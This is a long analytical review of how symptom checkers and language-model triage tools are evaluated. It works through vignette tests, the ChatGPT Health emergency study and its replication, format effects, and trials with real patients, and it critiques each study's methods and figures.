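A doctor who invents a heart attack case for a test tends to include the clues that make it recognisable. Ilicki and colleagues avoided this by starting from real failures. They drew their 69 vignettes from 146 official reports, made between 2010 and 2021, of events that had seriously harmed a patient or could have done. In each case, a trained person using decision software had misjudged the urgency, so the set contains at least some of what makes triage difficult in practice. The errors were also serious, whereas an invented set can be full of cases where a mistake would hardly matter.

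The symptom checker matched the guideline in 91% of the 390 trials and was safe in 94%, meaning that its disposition was at least as urgent as the guideline's. All 25 under-triaged trials came from four of the 64 remaining vignettes. The checker under-triaged two of these almost every time because of gaps in its questions, and the other two every time because its developers deliberately chose to treat some children with excessive thirst or urination as less urgent than the guideline does. All the under-triage therefore came from the checker's rules, which developers can review and change, rather than from random errors. Because the under-triaged trials were clustered in so few vignettes, the 390 trials carry less information than 390 separate patients would, and the published confidence interval of 91% to 96% for safety is too narrow.

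A system could score high on safety fairly easily with these cases. About 75% of the trials involved patients who needed care immediately, and none involved a patient who could safely wait at home. A system that told everyone to seek care at once would have been right in about 75% of trials and safe in all of them. The test is therefore useful for finding dangerous misses but measures over-triage poorly.

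The result also doesn't show that the checker is better than the telephone nurses. The sample includes only calls that people had got wrong, so the nurses' score on it is zero by design. A fair comparison would also include the calls they got right, some of which the checker might have got wrong.

Real cases also become somewhat easier when they are turned into vignettes. Whoever wrote the report already knew that something had gone wrong, and may have stated the crucial symptom more plainly than the caller did. The researchers left out extremely atypical cases, and where a report didn't include how the symptoms began, they told the testers to assume a sudden start. They also set the right answers themselves, and their affiliations include Platform24, a Swedish digital health company. The finding would be more convincing if an independent team reached it using the same reports. Even so, this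 is probably the most useful kind of vignette test to copy for an operator with access to its own incident reports.

### Repeatable answers and missed red flags

A chatbot may give different advice when the same patient asks twice. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested whether reducing this variation makes the advice safer. Harada paired invented Japanese patients with written symptoms and asked gpt-4o-mini to choose one of ten actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. The pairs fell into three groups of 24: mild, intermediate and red-flag. For nearly all the red-flag pairs, only going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance counted as acceptable.

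Language models build a reply by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and a setting called temperature controls how they choose among them. At a temperature of 1, the model picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, while at 0 it almost always picks the most probable word. Harada ran the cases at both settings, with two versions of the prompt, and analysed 3,342 replies.

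In the red-flag group, lowering the temperature raised agreement between runs from about 0.45 to just over 0.9, where 1 means the same action every time. Under-triage stayed between 99.7% and 100% at every setting. At a temperature of 1, the model's recommendations varied among several inadequate actions, and at 0 it mostly repeated one of them. It usually recommended self-care for a sudden severe headache, for a swollen face with throat discomfort and for bleeding that would not stop. Reducing randomness helps when the most probable answer is right, but here that answer was wrong, so the model gave it more consistently.

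Harada also found that the model often marked these cases as needing immediate action but recommended self-care. A scorer who looked only for urgent language would have missed the failure.

The near-total failure rate is weak evidence about today's chatbots. The model is small and old, the red-flag group included only six symptom descriptions, and the model was prompted to act as a layperson, not a clinician. It may have been predicting what an ordinary person would do rather than giving advice. The lack of errors on mild cases is also weak evidence, because eight of the ten actions counted as acceptable and only an emergency department or ambulance counted as an error. The repeatability finding is stronger because it depends on how the setting works, not on which model is used.

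### When the rules and the answer key share a source

One response to unreliable chatbots is to let a language model read the case but not decide the disposition. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for telephone triage, built around GPT-5.2. The system reads the nurse's note of a call, picks out the caller's age, sex and main complaint, and selects one of 314 guidelines. It then answers that guideline's yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is vomiting blood. The questions run from most to least urgent, and the first "yes" determines the disposition. A reviewer can trace every recommendation to one question and its answer, which is impossible with an ordinary chatbot's reply.

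The system reached 98% accuracy on 50 scenarios. Two earlier methods of using language models for triage reached 70% and 58% when re-run on the same model, GPT-5.2. Five expert nurses had reached 94.4%.

The same team wrote the guidelines and the scenarios. Each scenario was built to test a single question in a single guideline, and the "right" disposition is the one attached to that question. The 98% therefore means that the system carried out the guidelines correctly in 49 of 50 cases. As in the Swedish test, a mistake in the guidelines themselves would not show up.

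The shared source also skews the comparison against the two earlier methods, which had no access to the guidelines. Some of their errors may be defensible advice that isn't in the guidelines. They also used their own urgency scales, one with four levels and one with five, so the three percentages measure slightly different tasks.

In a further experiment, Janiszewski and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on a larger set of 566 scenarios. The model alone was right 47% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 90% when the researchers pasted the relevant guideline into its prompt, and the full question-by-question procedure reached 95%. Most of the improvement came from giving the model the guideline on which the answer key was based.

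The researchers acknowledge the circularity. They also tested the system on two outside sets of vignettes, where its accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. On the first set, more than half of the errors were cases where the system reached no disposition, which a service could handle by passing the caller to a nurse. On the second, the 2015 set, most errors were definite recommendations for the wrong level of care. Clinical experts judged that the outside cases gave too little information to choose a disposition without further questions. That may excuse some of the errors, but people who contact a triage service also leave out information.

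The 98% is encouraging for an operator that has already adopted these guidelines and wants software to follow them. But to learn whether patients would get the right advice, the operator needs to compare the software's answers with those of people who did not write the guidelines, or with what later happened to patients.

### Complete, tidy and already selected

A vignette usually contains everything needed to reach the right answer. Cortico's summaries state that any symptom not listed was asked about and is absent, and ALLMTS likewise treats whatever the note omits as a "no". The woman with the tight chest may not mention that her jaw aches, because she blames it on her teeth. A vignette would already include that symptom, so a system that would never have asked about it loses no marks.

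*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on cases revealed in stages. At each stage, the models could ask for more information, suggest self-care, or recommend routine or urgent care. With a short instruction to be safe and practical, they were right 73.9% of the time once they had all the facts, but only 58.4% of the time across all stages. Part of that gap may exist because the mix of right answers was different at the final stage. The models more clearly failed to ask for information. When asking was the right step, they did so 33.5% of the time with the instruction and only 19.0% without it. Usually they recommended a routine appointment instead.

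A chatbot can also ask its questions too late in a reply for them to be useful. Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT-5.5 only that they felt dizzy and wanted to know what to do. The reply began with self-care tips, followed by a long list of reasons to call an ambulance. Its questions came at the end, where a dizzy person might never reach them.

Written cases are also tidy. Whoever writes a vignette chooses the details that matter and states them in clear words, such as "sudden severe headache that worsens with movement". A patient might type that their head has been killing them since the gym, then write three sentences about a new pillow. Kopka and colleagues rated 17 of the 19 studies in their review as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect, most often because the cases were invented and clear-cut. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*,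 a commentary on a trial with real users, notes that a language model's accuracy dropped sharply once people supplied the information themselves.

Researchers also remove some difficult cases before testing. Xiao and colleagues dropped questions that were too incomplete to judge or on which their panel could not agree. Cortico set aside cases whose right answer was unclear from the summary. In its audit, reviewers judged the models' answers unsafe in 27.0% of the cases set aside, compared with 14.8% of those kept. These exclusions are reasonable because nobody can score an answer without knowing the right one. But patients with unclear symptoms still use front-door tools, and they are the hardest to triage.

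Testing on real patients from a clinic or hospital solves only part of the problem, because those people have already decided to seek care. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, argue that neither vignettes nor samples from healthcare facilities are enough to judge tools that people use at home. They recommend recruiting participants in advance and having them record their symptoms as they occur, along with any care they then use.

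## A worked example: the ChatGPT Health emergency test and its replication

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, under-triaged 52% of emergencies. News outlets repeated the figure widely, usually without the details needed to interpret it. Ticong (2026), in *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, wrote that the tool misjudged more than half of serious medical emergencies, and Digital Health ran the headline *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. The 52% comes from two medical conditions, mostly from one of them. A second research group has since tested six other models on the same cases and found under-triage rates from 17% to 50%, depending on how the models had to answer.

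### How the researchers ran the test

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and the team tested it from 9 to 11 January. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests, pulse and a physical examination.

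They then ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, each in a new conversation, which gave 960 responses. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. In half of the variants, the patient passed on someone's opinion, such as a friend's remark that it was nothing serious. In half, the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as poor insurance or lack of transport. Two test cases that differ in only one feature are called paired cases, and comparing them shows whether that feature changes the disposition.

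Three doctors on the team separately chose the right disposition for each vignette, using published guidelines, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90). They had four levels to choose from:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Half of the vignettes had one right answer, and the 52% comes only from these. For the other half, the borderline cases, the doctors accepted two neighbouring levels.

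The prompt required ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message, explain its view in at most 150 words, and state its confidence as a percentage. It also had to pick a single letter, even if it would normally have asked questions. This makes scoring easy because nobody has to convert a paragraph of advice into a triage level, but very few people write to a chatbot like that. A referee made this point in the published peer reviews and suggested letting the tool answer freely. The team kept the letters, arguing that they make scoring reproducible, and listed the format as a limitation.

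### Where the 52% comes from

Only four of the 60 vignettes had "emergency department now" as the sole right answer, and they describe two patients. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who is still wheezing after using a rescue inhaler four times. The other is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Each vignette was run in 16 variants, and ChatGPT Health chose "within 24 to 48 hours" in 33 of the 64 responses (52%).

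One of the referees was worried by the small number of emergencies. In reply, the team tested four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. They ran these on 27 January, possibly on a different build of the model. The study's supplementary tables give the count of under-triaged responses for each condition:

| Condition | Symptoms only | With test results and examination |
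|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six conditions, ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 33 of 192 responses (17%). The rate was 88% for asthma and 3% for the other five conditions combined. None of these figures shows how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in actual use. The researchers chose the conditions, and a different six could have produced almost any overall rate. Each condition also counts equally in the total, however common it is among the tool's users.

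The number of responses also makes the evidence look larger than it is. The same referee pointed out that most of the 16 variants barely changed the answers, so the team had not really tested the model 960 times. For emergencies, it makes more sense to count conditions, and ChatGPT Health mostly missed one of the six. Even if those six were a random sample of emergencies, which they were not, that result would be compatible with the model mostly missing anywhere from under 1% to over 60% of all emergency conditions.

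A stricter reference standard could also have made the headline result worse. For twelve of the borderline scenarios, including suspected appendicitis, a bleeding stomach and a painful red eye with loss of vision, the panel accepted either "24 to 48 hours" or "emergency department now". ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent answer 72.7% of the time, and the researchers counted it as correct. If the panel had accepted only the emergency department for all twelve, most of ChatGPT Health's answers to them would have counted as under-triage.

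The asthma result is still worrying, whatever percentage it is counted in. In the version with test results, the patient's oxygen level is low, peak flow (how fast the patient can breathe out) is 62% of the patient's best, and carbon dioxide is slightly raised. Together these suggest the patient's breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health called the carbon dioxide level "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but discounted the danger because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences" and advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

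The ketoacidosis errors follow a similar pattern. ChatGPT Health triaged correctly in all 16 responses to symptoms alone, but under-triaged in 5 of the other 16, where the prompt included blood tests confirming the diagnosis. Several of those five responses identified the condition correctly but described the patient's normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring. Even mild ketoacidosis needs emergency treatment. As in Harada's audit, a response can identify the danger and still recommend too little care, so evaluators should score the explanation and the recommended level of care separately.

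Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises textbook emergencies but misses those where the danger lies in what will happen next. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told OPB that the tool had trouble with scenarios involving an "element of time" (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only two of the six conditions developed over time, and ChatGPT Health got one of those right 27 times out of 32.

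The tool's stated confidence averaged 79% on correct answers and 76% on wrong ones, and even that small gap was no longer reliable when the team compared answers to the same vignette. An operator therefore could not have used stated confidence to decide which patients to hand to a nurse.

### Over-triage, remarks and patient characteristics

ChatGPT Health over-triaged patients who could safely stay at home in 65% of responses (83 of 128). It mostly told these patients to book an appointment. It sent none of them to the emergency room, although Futurism's *Grok, Am I Sick?* reported that it had done so for 64% of people who did not need immediate care.

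Some of that advice may have been sensible. The over-triage rate was 34% when the scenarios included test results and 95% when they didn't. The researchers had made the symptom-only versions by removing the results, but kept the same right answer. In the mild sore throat scenario, they removed a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection. ChatGPT Health then suggested getting checked for strep in most responses, and each of those counted as an error. Another of the four home-care scenarios described a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and ChatGPT Health over-triaged it in 31 of 32 responses. Many doctors would want to see that patient at some point, though not urgently.

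The remarks from friends and family produced the study's only statistically significant result among eight planned comparisons. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's answer differed from its baseline answer in 3.3% of responses without a remark (8 of 240) and 13.3% with one (32 of 240). Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Futurism wrongly reported that the tool was "almost 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms". Answers changed four times as often with a remark, and the study counted any change from baseline, whether or not it downplayed symptoms.

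First, the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of probabilities, especially here because it comes from a statistical model that compares answers within each scenario. The percentage of answers that changed was about four times as high with a remark. Second, the changes went in both directions. Of the 40 changed answers, counting those with and without a remark, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more. The remarks included both false alarms and false reassurance. Thirty of the 32 changed answers that followed a remark were still within the range the doctors accepted. In cases with one right answer, under-triage was a little lower with a remark (13.4% against 17.9%), but the difference could easily be chance.

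Mentioning an obstacle to care had no significant effect, and neither did race or sex. The tool under-triaged in 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients. But the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients, so the paper's claim that ChatGPT Health was "showing resistance to sociodemographic biases" is too strong. In the ketoacidosis case with blood tests, the tool under-triaged in 4 of 8 responses for Black patients and 1 of 8 for white patients. With numbers this small, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The prompts also stated race only for Black patients. Settling the question would take a much larger test designed for it.

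### Crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can show a banner below its reply that offers help and links to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. One scenario describes a 27-year-old who has had suicidal thoughts for weeks, has thought of a method and is asking for help. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the scenario included only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood test results, so those patients would not have seen the crisis line. The replies to both versions recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the panel accepted.

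This is a clear failure, because normal blood tests say nothing about the risk of suicide.

At a referee's request, the team wrote five more scenarios, bringing the total to seven scenarios and 224 responses. The banner appeared at least once in only 4 of the 14 vignettes. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Nadkarni describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", meaning they appeared more reliably for patients in less danger.

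The supplementary counts support a weaker claim, that the alerts were erratic rather than inverted. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses for patients with active suicidal thoughts who had a method in mind, 23 of 96 for those with active thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 for a patient with only passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up. If the alerts were inverted, the passive case should have had the highest rate, but it had the lowest. In each of the two larger groups, all the banners came from a single scenario. In one of these scenarios, adding normal test results raised the banner count from 7 of 16 responses to all 16. The team told the referees that it saw no systematic relationship between the banner and either severity or test results. For an operator, erratic alerts are hardly better than inverted ones, since nobody can plan around a safeguard that appears unpredictably.

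### The same cases in a different format

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the 52% came from the way the original researchers had posed the question. They ran two studies, and the second undercut the main conclusion they had drawn from the first.

The first study tested five models on 17 scenarios, written with the help of language models under a doctor's direction. The models were right 63.6% of the time under exam-style rules like those of the original test, and 70.1% of the time when they received ordinary patient messages and could answer freely. All five recognised ketoacidosis every time, but the patient in that scenario was much more obviously ill than the one in the original test, with three days of missed insulin, vomiting and rapid breathing.

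The most striking result came from one asthma case, where the researchers changed only the answer format. They ran the case 25 times per model in each format. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Had to pick a letter | Answered in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
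| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The title of an early version of the paper, which contained only this study, stated that format, not capability, drives triage failure. That claim was too strong because the study did not use the original scenarios, and its comparison between exam-style rules and ordinary messages changed several things at once.

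The second study fixed both problems. The researchers gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all 60 of the original vignettes in the baseline variant (a white man, with no remark and no obstacle to care). They used either the original wording or a rewrite with the same facts in the style of a patient's message. A second doctor checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the urgency or content. The models answered with either a letter or free text, and two language models converted each free-text answer to a letter.

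| Wording and answer format | Right, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style message, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time free text did worse, and much worse on the emergency vignettes. (The 17% in the first row matches the 17% from pooling the original six conditions only by coincidence.) Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their earlier claim, that natural conversation restores the models' performance, does not hold in general.

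The jump from 21% to 50% seems to come mostly from the scale. In free text, the models typically told the ketoacidosis patient without test results to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. They told the asthma patient to be seen within hours. But the four-level scale has nothing between "emergency department now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". The judges, who were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the "if" clauses, rounded same-day advice down to "24 to 48 hours". This rounding produced every free-text "miss". When the models had to choose a letter themselves for the same ketoacidosis message, they rounded up to the emergency department all 12 times.

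The scores cannot settle whether the free-text advice was medically good enough. The checking doctor, who did not know the judges' scores, reviewed two replies to these emergency vignettes and considered both safe and appropriate. The doctor also rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe overall, and did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. But this is one doctor's opinion against that of the three who set the original answers, and the sample was small and deliberately filled with difficult cases. The asthma patient without test results is also the only case that the models mostly failed to send to the emergency department in every format, so rounding cannot fully explain the results.

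Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers made escalation depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches, but they point to a weakness in both research groups' tests, which did not let the patient reply even though a conditional answer is often only the first step of triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask its questions before anyone scores its disposition. They call this the most important missing experiment in the field, and an operator could run it fairly cheaply.

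### What the replication cannot show

The models produced a new answer in each format, so a difference between formats may reflect a change in what the models recommended, a change in how the judges scored it, or both. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim only that measured accuracy depends on format, not that they have shown the failures come from format instead of capability. The comparison between letter answers is also imperfect, because the original prompt asked for an explanation and the patient-style prompt forbade one.

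They also did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, where they work. They ran other models directly, without whatever instructions and safeguards OpenAI adds to its product. Comparing their 17% with the original 52% is therefore misleading, because both the systems and the variants differ. On the same four baseline vignettes, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one, or 25%. That comparison is fairer but very noisy. The baseline variant was the only one of 16 in which ChatGPT Health sent the symptom-only asthma patient to the emergency department.

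Leaving out the other variants may also have made the models look better than they are. In a separate check, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models all 16 variants of the symptom-only emergency vignettes, with the original prompt. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for the ketoacidosis patient in all eight variants without a remark from someone else, but in only one of the eight with a remark. The original study had found no such effect in clear-cut cases. This result comes from one model and one patient, but the drop from eight to one is large enough that evaluators should include a friend's reassuring remark in any emergency test.

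### Where the format takes effect

A follow-up study by Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked inside three smaller models to find at what point the answer format starts to matter. The internal workings of these models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B, are open to inspection. The researchers gave each model the same patient messages with and without the instruction to answer with a letter, and recorded its internal activity.

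They then trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether the case might need an emergency department. In both formats, the classifier scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on the patient description, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal was weaker at the point where the model picks its letter. The internal features that the researchers had linked to medical content were active while the model processed the case, but inactive when it chose the letter. The researchers also shuffled which letter stood for which level of care, and this ruled out a simple tendency to choose a particular option, such as the third.

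So these models appear to encode how urgent a case is, and the format affects how they turn that information into an answer. Free-text answers were 17 points more accurate than letter answers in the smallest model, 10 points less accurate in the larger Gemma, and 7 points less accurate in Qwen, though the Qwen difference could be chance. The study shows where the difference appears but not what causes it, and other internal differences that the researchers did not measure may also matter. These models are also far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

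If the same is true of larger models, some triage errors might be easy to fix, because an operator can change how a system has to answer without retraining it. In their replication, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran a small trial of this idea, adding an instruction to reason like an experienced clinician and to keep the seriousness of a condition separate from how soon the patient needs to be seen. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% on the patient-style messages, up from 74.2% in free text, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 66.7%, down from 80.8%. Each result comes from a single run. An operator that writes its own instructions has to test the system with them in place, since the bare model's score could be too high or too low.

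### OpenAI's reply and the product since then

OpenAI welcomed the research but disputed its relevance. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said the company built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context, not for a verdict on a single prompt. Gizmodo reports the related argument that follow-up questions can change the risk assessment. OpenAI also told Pulse Today that it continuously updates the model.

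According to Digital Health Insights, the original researchers acknowledged that the tool works through conversation, but pointed out that their vignettes were standardised and clearly written. They argue in their paper that a tool which under-triages patients when given clear, complete information is unlikely to do better with the incomplete accounts that real people give.

Neither side has fully made its case. The high share of conditional answers in the replication supports OpenAI's point that one reply is not a whole triage. But follow-up questions help only if the patient has something important left to add. In the five ketoacidosis misses, the blood tests had already established the diagnosis, and in the asthma case with test results, the message already included the warning signs. On the other hand, real patients may leave out important details until asked, which the researchers' argument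 doesn't account for. OpenAI could test whether follow-up questions help by running the same emergencies as full conversations, and publish the results.

The product has changed since January, so the 52% figure, already a poor summary of the tool tested then, is an even poorer guide to the one people use now. The study's log shows that ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini at the time. In June, OpenAI made improved health answers available in ChatGPT's free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that this model performs about as well as its most advanced ones on the company's own health evaluations. On 23 July, OpenAI began offering the health feature to US users aged 18 and over, on the web and on iPhones.

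OpenAI's evaluations do not show whether the asthma failure has gone away. The nearest independent evidence is the respiratory test by Xiao and colleagues, in which ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk questions, one of them severely. That is encouraging, but the questions were different, and the researchers do not single out asthma attacks like the one in the January test. Mount Sinai says its team plans to test updated versions. Anyone else can do the same, because the original prompts and answers are public. A new test should include new asthma cases, however, since the old ones may be in newer models' training data.

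## Testing with real patients

Patients decide what to tell a triage system and whether to act on its answer, and written tests cover neither decision. If the woman with the tight chest leaves out that her father had a heart attack at 50, the system may miss a problem it would have caught from a vignette. Even if it tells her to go to an emergency department, she may wait an hour to see whether the feeling passes.

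People also report different things depending on who is asking. In *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* (Liu, Kaila and Koskela, 2024), patients at 18 Finnish health centres answered a symptom checker's questions, and a nurse then triaged them without seeing the result. After seeing it, the nurses changed their decisions for 19 of the 877 patients, each time moving closer to the checker's choice. They often explained that the patient had told the checker something different. Tests with vignettes can't show this difference because each vignette contains only one version of the patient's story.

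### Four studies in primary care

The four studies in the review by Alamoudi and colleagues, all of rule-based tools, came out between 2018 and 2024.

| Country | Tool | Compared with | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Web questionnaire at a health centre | Nurse's triage | 17.2% of 877 | 29% of 877 |
| Canada | Tablet in a waiting room | Doctor's triage | 2% of 581 | 27% of 281 in emergency departments |
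| Netherlands | Smartphone app | Telephone nurse's triage | 11% of 126 | 8% of 126 |
| United States | COVID-19 tool on a patient website | Emergency visit within 48 hours | 2 of 16 who made such a visit | Not reported |

Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%, but much of that spread comes from differing definitions. The Canadian researchers counted under-triage only where the tool missed an urgent problem and could have caused harm, while the Finnish figure includes every patient the checker rated less urgent than the nurse did. Alamoudi and colleagues tried to make three of the studies comparable by asking only whether the tool and the clinician agreed that the patient needed professional care. Pooled under-triage was 5.9%, with a confidence interval from 0.8% to 32.6%, which is too wide to help anyone choose a product.

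The choice of patients also affects the results. Chan, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage*, report that the Canadian tool over-triaged 27% of emergency department patients to hospital, but 7% of primary care patients. They suggest that people who had gone to hospital described more severe symptoms to the tool. The primary care figure is slightly below the review's published range.

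The Dutch study had 4,456 respondents, but its researchers could compare the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of them. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that the nurses thought 88 of the 126 should call a doctor. The app missed 14 of these people. That is 16% of the 88, a less reassuring figure than 11% of all 126. None of the 14 had life-threatening symptoms.

None of the four studies assessed adverse events, followed patients over time or graded the severity of harm. So although none reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools, this is weak evidence that the tools are safe. If a patient went home on bad advice and became seriously ill a week later, the results would not show it.

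None of the studies compared safety between social groups either. The Finnish researchers collected no age or sex data. The Canadian and US researchers had enough patient data to make some comparisons but did not.

Results from emergency departments are mixed. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* reports that symptom checkers tested there were right for 45% to 75% of patients and missed too many emergencies. In a more recent hospital study, a self-triage tool recognised serious conditions more often than nurses using a standard triage scale, but it also over-triaged more often.

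### How the Finnish study reached 97.6%

The Finnish checker, Omaolo, is a national service. Its 97.6% "safe" rate is the most favorable figure in the review, but data from the same 877 patients can support several other headline figures.

| Checker's choice compared with the nurse's | Patients | Share | How the researchers counted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level | 471 | 53.7% | Safe |
| More urgent | 255 | 29.1% | Safe |
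| Less urgent, but not from urgent to non-urgent or self-care | 130 | 14.8% | Safe |
| Less urgent, from urgent to non-urgent or self-care | 21 | 2.4% | Potentially unsafe |

A more cautious headline figure would be 83%, the share of patients for whom the checker's triage was at least as urgent as the nurse's. The 97.6% figure also includes the 130 patients in the third row.

Its denominator also includes patients who were never at risk of this error. Only the 344 of 877 patients whom nurses rated as urgent could count as potentially unsafe, and the 21 failures are 6.1% of that group. By the same rule, a system that told all 877 people to look after themselves would have scored about 61% "safe", and one that told everyone to seek urgent care would have scored 100%.

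Under this definition, a checker can under-triage a smaller share of patients than another and still have a lower safety figure. Liu and colleagues cite a separate study of 378 walk-in patients in which another checker, Ada, under-triaged 8.9%, about half Omaolo's rate. Yet Ada's published safety figure was lower, at 94.7%. Ada also over-triaged 57.1% of its patients. (Alamoudi and colleagues mistakenly describe the comparison with Omaolo as part of the Finnish study.) An operator would choose Omaolo by safety figure but Ada by under-triage rate. Neither ranking is reliable, because the patients and the nurses' triage scales differed between the studies.

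The safe rate also varied by complaint and was only 85% for dental or mouth problems. The published percentages imply that these problems made up nine of the 21 potentially unsafe cases.

The expert group that found no danger in the 21 cases was not fully independent. The researchers call it external, but five of its nine members worked on Omaolo or in its development department. The researchers had also collected no medical records, so the group could not base its finding on what later happened to the patients. The finding may well be correct, since a nurse saw every patient whatever the checker recommended. But because of that precaution, the study could not show what happens to people who follow Omaolo's advice at home. Liu and colleagues write that the safety results, which rest on one definition, were crucial to the service's continuation.

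### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether chatbots help people make these decisions. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right disposition for each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in each situation should consider.

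The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model, either GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314). The 301 people in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice.

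The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right disposition when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models. At most 34.5% of responses in any chatbot group named a relevant condition, and at most 44.2% gave the right disposition. The control group chose dispositions about as well as the chatbot groups and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

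Some of the models' knowledge went unused because participants did not give them enough information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message contained only part of what was needed. In seven of these, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

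Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two participants told GPT-4o that the student had a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly, a detail a doctor would have asked about. That participant got advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The scenario describes a bleed around the brain, so following the second piece of advice could be fatal.

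Information was also lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants included one in at most about a third of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that participants finally listed. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions, which is unsurprising because people who can do this have less need of a chatbot.

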